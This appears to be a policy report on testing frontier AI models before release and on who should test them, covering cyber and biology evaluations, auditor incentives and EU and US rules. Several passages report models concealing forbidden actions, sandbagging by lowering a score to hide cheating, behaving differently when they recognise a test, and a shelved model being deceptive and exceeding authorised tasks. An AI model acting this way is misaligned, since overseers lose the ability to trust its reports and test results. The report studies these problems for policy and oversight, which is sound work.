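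Some observers thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend in cyber ability, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. These benchmarks mostly measure exploit writing. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. The number of serious flaws companies reported rose sharply after the launch, but Project Glasswing also gave the companies up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which is heavily audited, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concludes that the wide release of such a model would force defenders to repair vulnerabilities much faster.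 In June, Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Mythos 5, and the US issued an export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A model's success on a capability test is usually stronger evidence than its failure. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break into that network, unless it cheated or had seen the answer in training, which testers can often find out by examining the successful run. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too few attempts, too little computing power or a poor prompt, and they can never be sure that they have tried every way of getting it to succeed.

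In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulation of an industrial control system. The Institute warned against reading much into this, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and never properly reached the industrial part. A month later, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Epoch AI identifies this as the version that Project Glasswing's participants had received on April 7, whereas the earlier results came from an early internal version. The model Anthropic released could therefore complete Cooling Tower from the start, so anyone reassured about it by the first result was mistaken.

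Even when a model stays the same, testers can miss an ability by chance, while an attacker can keep trying until the model succeeds. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time will fail five times in a row about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). One that succeeds 5 per cent of the time will fail ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰).

The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude about safeguards and conduct. Suppose they run 300 independent trials to see whether a model ever gives a harmful response, and it never does. If the true rate of harmful responses is *p*, the probability of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the testers cannot exclude at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would still produce a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

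(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Even a limit of 1 per cent allows for up to 10,000 failures if people use the model a million times.

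| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures this would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These figures are optimistic for two reasons. Testers often write a few prompts and vary the wording, and they learn much less from 300 variations on ten prompts than from 300 unrelated prompts. The trials must also resemble what users will do, and people trying to misuse a model will look for whatever the testers left out.

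Anthropic found behaviour this rare in early versions of Mythos Preview. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions during internal testing, they took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal them. One version came across the answer to a problem through a prohibited method, then made sure its own answer was not suspiciously accurate. If such behaviour occurred once in 100,000 trials, a test of 300 would miss it 99.7 per cent of the time. Anthropic saw no clear cases in the final version. It also tested whether the model could deliberately act at a chosen low rate, because a model that can do this could misbehave a few times in a large release but never in a small test.

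### A controlled trial with novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with biological work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the people assessing their work did not know who had used AI.

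Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6 per cent) of the 76 who had only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance. The result surprised many experts, because the same models were beating specialists on written biology tests.

So few people in either group finished that the result does not show AI was useless. The data are consistent with AI having cut the success rate to a quarter or raised it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, and they calculate that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two other results suggested a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks together, devised after the trial, estimated that AI made success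 about 1.4 times as likely, though it could not exclude a slight disadvantage.

Computer-based tests gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, across eight sets of written problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. A developer that relied on these written tests would therefore have reported a large danger, whereas the laboratory trial would have led it to report little or none.

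One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that no chatbot can teach. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a less reassuring explanation, based on the participants' conversations with the models. The 2025 models often gave wrong advice, including on steps that needed no practical skill, and models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The trial is therefore good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models but poor evidence about newer models, and it did not test experts.

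### How assessments go wrong

Weak elicitation is usually visible in the results. If a model's score is still rising when the testers run out of time or money, the score partly reflects their budget. The AI Security Institute allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks, and performance was still improving at that limit. Zhang found another sign in the novice study, where the models working alone often did better than the people using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. People who use AI every day may get much more out of the same model, so testers should report how the score changes with effort instead of giving a single figure.

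Saturation occurs when models score so close to the maximum that a test can no longer distinguish them. Early comparisons suggested that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests on which both models scored near the maximum and partly to testers using an early version of Mythos Preview. Newer, harder tests showed a clear gap. Saturation also removes the simplest argument for safety. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, explains that companies could once help rule out biological risk by showing that a model did worse than experts on written tests. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a high score does not establish whether a model poses a biological risk.

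When objective tests become too easy for a model, developers rely more on subjective evidence. Anthropic had to judge whether Mythos Preview could speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, but many of its objective tests had become too easy for the model. The company relied mainly on its staff's experience that the model could not replace senior researchers. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. Outsiders would find that judgement hard to check because it rests on the impressions of the developer's own employees.

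Good studies also take longer than companies are willing to wait. The laboratory trial ran for eight weeks, and a team of four spent more than a year on the whole project. According to METR, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The study cost $1.9 million, but money was less of an obstacle than finding people able to run it. METR suggests holding large trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. It adds that this works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result, which rules out models with open weights.

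Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because it can undermine an otherwise careful test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. A score of 0.89 means that, given one test and one real conversation at random, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. Elicitation matters here too, because asking every model the same questions understated the ability by up to 0.08.

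A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, or may not act differently if it does. Anthropic examined this by reading Mythos Preview's internal activity while another AI system put it through staged scenarios. About 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed signs that it recognised a test, mostly without any mention in its written output, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In ordinary coding work the figure was about 0.3 per cent. When researchers suppressed the internal signals of awareness in an earlier version, it misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping with harmful requests, but still less than two older models did without suppression. The tests therefore made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was, but its good conduct mostly did not depend on recognising a test.

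A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, to avoid the safeguards that a high score would bring. Some diesel cars similarly ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. Anthropic had another of its models grade 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging, and a researcher reviewed the 20 most suspicious. In the one that qualified as possible sandbagging, the model had found the answers to a task by going where it was not supposed to, and then chose a less accurate solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Its stated aim was to hide that it had cheated rather than to avoid safeguards, but it still adjusted its score to influence what testers believed, which is the most worrying part of sandbagging.

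This check works only if the model reveals its intentions in text that a grader can read. Testers can partly get around this by training the model further on the task itself, which makes an ability harder to hide but takes time. They can also compare test behaviour with records of real use. Both methods require more access than an ordinary customer account provides.

Tests can be dangerous too. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models acting against their developers' intentions as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

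### Forecasting the next model

An assessment describes a model that already exists, but governments and developers need months or years to prepare laws and safeguards, so they have to estimate what models will be able to do by then. They usually do this by extending a trend, which can quickly go out of date. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, equivalent to growing 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026, it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Nobody yet knows whether the two models mark a new trend or a single jump.

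Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the laboratory trial's results before they were reported. They were virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of the share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
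|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, even though they knew the most about the work. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than expertise. It is better evidence that even well-informed people could not predict how a high score on written tests would translate into practical help. But in hacking, where a test on a simulated network is close to the real activity, the forecasts were too low.

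Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a future result would change their estimates. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, the median forecaster would raise the estimated chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Such forecasts can help officials decide, before a company's release depends on the answer, which result should lead to action.

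Because forecasts are this unreliable, some researchers want warnings that depend on them less. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes tracking the smaller skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Developers would tell government institutes as soon as they found one of these skills, and the warnings would become more serious as a model acquired more of them. A model that lacks even one cannot yet do the dangerous thing, although testers would again have to show that the skill is absent. But a model could have several of the skills and still be far from having the dangerous capability, and many of them, such as planning or writing code, are what customers pay for.

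An early-warning threshold also needs a safety margin, so that there is time to act before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose officials measure hacking ability by the length of task a model can complete, in hours of human work, and consider 40 hours dangerous. Suppose also that developers need six months to build safeguards. If task length doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in six months, so the warning threshold should be about 24 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the threshold should be about 17 hours. If officials set the threshold at 24 hours and task length then doubled every 4.7 months, developers would have only three and a half months to build the safeguards.

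The interval between tests adds to the delay. If officials test every six months, a model could cross the threshold the day after a test and go undetected until the next one, so at the faster rate the threshold would have to drop to about 7 hours. Many harmless models would cross a threshold that low. This would be tolerable if crossing it only required the developer to start building safeguards and inform a government institute, but a government that blocked releases at the same point would hold back models with less than a fifth of the ability it was worried about.

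## Choosing the tester and the terms of access

Whoever tests a model decides which dangers to look for, how long to search and how to describe a doubtful result, so a government that wants reliable tests has to decide who should run them. The main candidates are the developer, a government institute, a private auditor that the developer hires, and a private body that the government licenses, which American bills call an independent verification organisation.

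| Tester | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best | Loses money if the model fails | Can test during training | Complete |
| Government institute | Can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking | Takes no fee from the developer, but politicians control its budget and leadership | Depends on staffing | Whatever the developer agrees to, unless a law says more |
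| Auditor the developer hires | Varies, since the field is new | Wants the developer to hire it again | Can fit the developer's schedule | Whatever the contract or the law allows |
| Licensed verifier | Government can set a minimum | Can lose its licence, but the developer may still choose and pay it | Can follow the developer all year | Potentially all internal records, if the law requires it |

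### What a tester needs from the developer

Developers usually give testers a few weeks at most before a release. This is often too little time, because a low score from a hurried test may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

Testers also need a version without safeguards, since someone who stole the weights or found a way around the refusals could use abilities that don't show up in the protected version. They can find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat by testing the protected version as well.

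The tester also needs the right version of the model. The AI Security Institute first tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. An access agreement should therefore require the developer to identify each version it supplies and to provide the final one before release.

Internal records can show how a model behaves in ordinary work, which matters if it acts differently when it detects that it is being tested. They can also reveal tests that the developer ran but left out of its report. These records contain trade secrets, so a developer has more reason to withhold them than to withhold the model itself.

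Finally, testers need freedom to publish. If the developer can veto a report, the public will mostly see favourable ones. Some details should stay secret, since a full account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help others do the same. One solution would be to let testers publish their conclusions without the developer's consent and send the dangerous details only to the government.

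### Developers testing their own models

California's law relies heavily on developers' expertise. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

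A developer that tests its own model has a financial interest in passing it and can make the standard easy to meet. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its practices only briefly and in general terms. Outside testers should still ask for the developer's own results, which can save them weeks of work, but they need to be able to reproduce the important ones.

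### Government institutes

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*, and it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

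NIST says the new agreements let CAISI test models before release, continue testing them afterwards and do joint research with the developers. Testers may work in classified environments, where they can use secret information that a private auditor would rarely have. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no right to see internal records and no commitment to publish. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer that disliked CAISI's findings could presumably withhold its next model.

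CAISI also gets outside help designing tests. In October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for public and private clients, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. The government chose the subject, Scale developed the test and tried it on about 30 models, and officials decide what the results mean for policy, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The models got about half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. This arrangement gives the government skills it lacks, but a test builder with private clients needs rules on conflicts of interest.

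A public institute can still face political pressure. The government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact in government and must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. Both duties could make it reluctant to publish bad news about an American model.

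CAISI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials said it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money.

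CAISI still publishes some work. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. But guidance on how to test does not replace results, and members of Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports on particular systems had stopped. The White House has not published its own voluntary testing framework either, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

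The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget of $10 million a year. It has published results for named models, along with the limits of each test. So when a newer version of Mythos Preview passed the industrial test that an early version had failed, anyone who had relied on the first result could correct the mistake.

Another concern is that one agency may both set the standard and apply it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for giving both jobs to the director of the National Security Agency, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers.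 However, they depend on the Defense Department, so they are less independent of the government than of the industry.

### Auditors that developers hire

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with its new law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify this as the main way the state goes further than California and New York. Most of the law takes effect a year earlier, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the state's attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce the law, and that private citizens cannot sue under it.

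A compliance audit covers less than a capability assessment. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations and might do this without testing a model. A developer would also find it easier to show that it had followed its safety framework if the framework was vague.

Bullock doubts that the Illinois system will work well even within these limits. The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted standards, but it does not explicitly authorise any agency to write more detailed rules. The developer also pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, until the risk of a lawsuit is almost the only thing that discourages companies from hiring an auditor that approves everything. He considers the audit provisions well designed but thinks a state government lacks the capacity to run such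 a programme.

Concern for its reputation might not be enough to stop an auditor from being lenient. Nobody would trust a firm that had approved a dangerous developer, but there are so few frontier developers that an auditor that offends one could lose a large share of its possible business.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different incentives would make auditors more honest comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay private auditors, who were supposed to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. The average audit cost about 24,000 rupees, less than proper measurements would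 have cost, which suggests that auditors made up some of the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
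- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limits. For airborne particles, they reported that 7 per cent of readings were over the limit, but the rechecks put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

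| Particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But some false reporting continued, as the figures for particles show.

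The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with nearly all the improvement at the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues say this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders. The other plants had less to fear from an accurate report. An honest audit of an AI developer would likewise have little effect if nobody acted on it.

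The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, against a tentative estimate of $7,300 in benefits.

Parts of this system would transfer well to AI. A government laboratory could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model, which may be easier than remeasuring a boiler's smoke, since the boiler's output changes from day to day. An opinion that a company's safeguards are adequate would be harder to recheck. An AI auditor may also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated clients for more than a year at a time.

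### Licensed verifiers

The federal FRONTIER Act bill would add government licensing to private auditing. Under the bill, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* explains it, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the verifiers. The bill sorts developers of models above 10²⁶ operations by revenue and by their spending on AI over the previous 36 months:

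- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need an independent compliance audit every year.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment.

The verifier's job would be much broader than the Illinois auditor's. It would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. It could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

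Licensing would address Bullock's complaint about vague standards, because the Under Secretary could set detailed requirements. It would do less to prevent leniency, because the developer would still hire the verifier, and the summary does not provide for random assignment or central payment. In Gujarat, the regulator already certified auditors and could strike off any who filed false reports, yet false reports were common. The threat of losing a licence probably works only if somebody rechecks the verifier's work.

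The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. These reports might expose a lack of independence but would not change who pays the verifiers. A stronger bill would charge developers a fee, pay verifiers from a common fund, assign them for several years at a time and have CAISI repeat some of their tests. According to the summary, the Under Secretary could make rules on licensing and oversight, which might cover some of these changes, but it would be better for Congress to write them into the law. The changes matter more because the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements, and it names the Illinois law as one of its targets.

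### How many testers a government needs

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that six developers each release four models a year and that every model needs 30 days of testing:

6 developers × 4 releases × 30 days = 720 days of testing a year

720 ÷ 365 ≈ 2 evaluations running at all times

Two teams would be enough only if the releases were evenly spaced and nobody fell behind. If developers finished their models at random times, three or more evaluations would overlap about 32 per cent of the time, and the institute would need four teams to keep up about 95 per cent of the time. If each team had ten specialists who cost $250,000 a year each, four teams would cost $10 million a year, which is CAISI's entire budget, before any spending on computing. The Great American AI Act, the earlier discussion draft in Congress, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Bullock.

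An institute with a single team could complete about 12 of the 24 evaluations, or it could give all 24 models 15 days each and accept a greater risk of missing something. If it tested only 12 and the law let developers release models without waiting, the other 12 would reach the public untested. If developers had to wait, the queue would grow by 12 models a year, and after one year a newly finished model would wait nearly 12 months to be tested. A harmless model could then wait as long as a dangerous one, and officials would come under great pressure to approve models quickly.

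An understaffed institute should therefore briefly check every model and save the full 30 days for those that show a large jump in ability or have much weaker safeguards. It could also accept more of the developers' own results, as American aviation regulators did when they let Boeing's employees certify parts of its aircraft, but it would still need enough experts of its own to tell when those results were wrong.

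## What current rules require before release

In most places, a developer must assess a frontier model's risks and describe its safety practices before release, but does not need anyone's permission. China is the main exception.

Western legislators have borrowed heavily from policies that AI developers wrote for themselves. CSIS compared nine bills, codes and voluntary schemes from the US, Europe and the AI industry and found four requirements in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment, and measures to reduce risks. In US states, modest bills that matched existing company practice became law, while the strictest bills failed.

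### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published promise to add safeguards to a model, or hold it back, if the model reaches a stated capability threshold. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is typical. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, and promises not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. At the next level, "Critical", the company also promises safeguards during development. A group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, management decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

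The weak point is management's decision, because the people who want to release the model also interpret the threshold, judge the safeguards and can rewrite the framework.

Companies sometimes decide against a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). These tests check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

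This is good evidence that an internal decision can stop a commercially important model, but weaker evidence that published thresholds can. The thresholds in the 2025 framework concern dangerous abilities, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its conduct, so an outsider could not have used them to predict the decision. OpenAI may also have lost little by stopping the model, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

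Developers have failed to keep some other promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other leading developers promised to publish information about their models' risks and safeguards. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety document, which it published weeks later. Google faced no penalty because the Seoul commitments do not include any.

Companies have also loosened the frameworks themselves:

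- In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.
- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its framework, which was to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. TIME reported that the company now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

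Both companies pointed to competition. Anthropic argued that one careful developer would achieve little by stopping while others carried on. This is partly right, because the less careful developers would then set the pace. But these promises are now weakest when rivals are taking the greatest risks, which is when the public most needs them. A law that applied to every developer would remove this excuse.

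### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice detailing how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must persuade the Commission that another method is adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined.

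The Safety and Security chapter describes a sequence of steps:

1. The developer writes a safety framework, which includes the level of risk it will accept, and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.
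3. It tests the model for each risk, normally with help from independent outside evaluators.
4. It compares the results with the levels it set, allowing a margin for error, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.
5. It sends the AI Office a model report explaining that judgement.

The fourth step sets a condition for release, which none of the American laws does. But the developer chooses the acceptable level of risk and decides whether the model meets it. The developer can also skip outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. CSIS points out that the AI Act itself does not require outside evaluation.

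The timing also favours the developer. The model report is due by the day of release, and the developer does not have to wait for the AI Office to read it. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim report first and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. European officials may therefore not see the complete case for a model's safety until three weeks after the public starts using it.

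The Commission's main powers apply after release. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

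Enforcement is at an early stage. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, a much milder step than ordering a developer to recall a model. Enforcement will be harder when a developer has followed every step of the Code but the AI Office thinks it accepted too much risk.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds, assesses catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards, protects its model weights and uses outside evaluators.

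When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessment, the results and any outside involvement. It may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer can still loosen its framework, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but it must publish any major change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

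The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. A developer that publishes an honest account of serious risks and has kept its own promises can release the model the same day. Those promises can be as minimal as the ones in xAI's brief framework.

Whether a release is legal can depend on the wording of the developer's own framework. In February 2026, according to Fortune, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber ability, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

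Before SB 53, this would have been an argument about a company's good faith, but California's attorney general can now take such a case to court. The law also gives companies an incentive to use vague wording, which the state could reduce by setting a minimum level of detail. In their Carnegie Endowment study, Singer and colleagues list the detail of frameworks among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years, along with which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports.

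Singer and colleagues see California's law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. That is a fair defence of a law that sets no safety standard, provided it produces the evidence. They think California still has to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents, and will need a response if AI fully automates AI research.

Legislators removed some stronger provisions from earlier versions. In July 2025, California's bill gained a requirement to hire outside evaluators, but lost it before the final vote, CSIS reports. New York's RAISE Act also began with such a requirement, which met fierce opposition. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act instead requires disclosures similar to California's. None of the newer state bills revives the "kill switch",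 a requirement to be able to shut a model down completely. That requirement helped make an earlier California bill so controversial that the governor vetoed it.

New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Most of the Illinois act takes effect on the same day. From 2028, Illinois will also be the first of the three states to require a yearly independent audit of whether developers keep their promises.

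The American laws cover a narrower set of harms than the European one. The state bills count a risk as catastrophic only above a high threshold, such as 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS, while the EU also considers violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm.

The penalties differ even more. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of revenue, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for repeat violations. Bad publicity probably deters a company of this size more than the state penalties do.

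### The US federal framework

The federal government has no comparable law. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to models with advanced cyber abilities. An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

After this review, the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", who use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities. Under the Federal Register text, the government and the developer choose these partners together. The Federation of American Scientists objects that there are no public criteria for choosing them, so nobody can judge whether a company was fairly excluded.

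Voluntary testing has had some success. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered weaknesses that the companies later fixed. Developers have good reason to cooperate with such tests, because the government finds flaws in their products at no charge.

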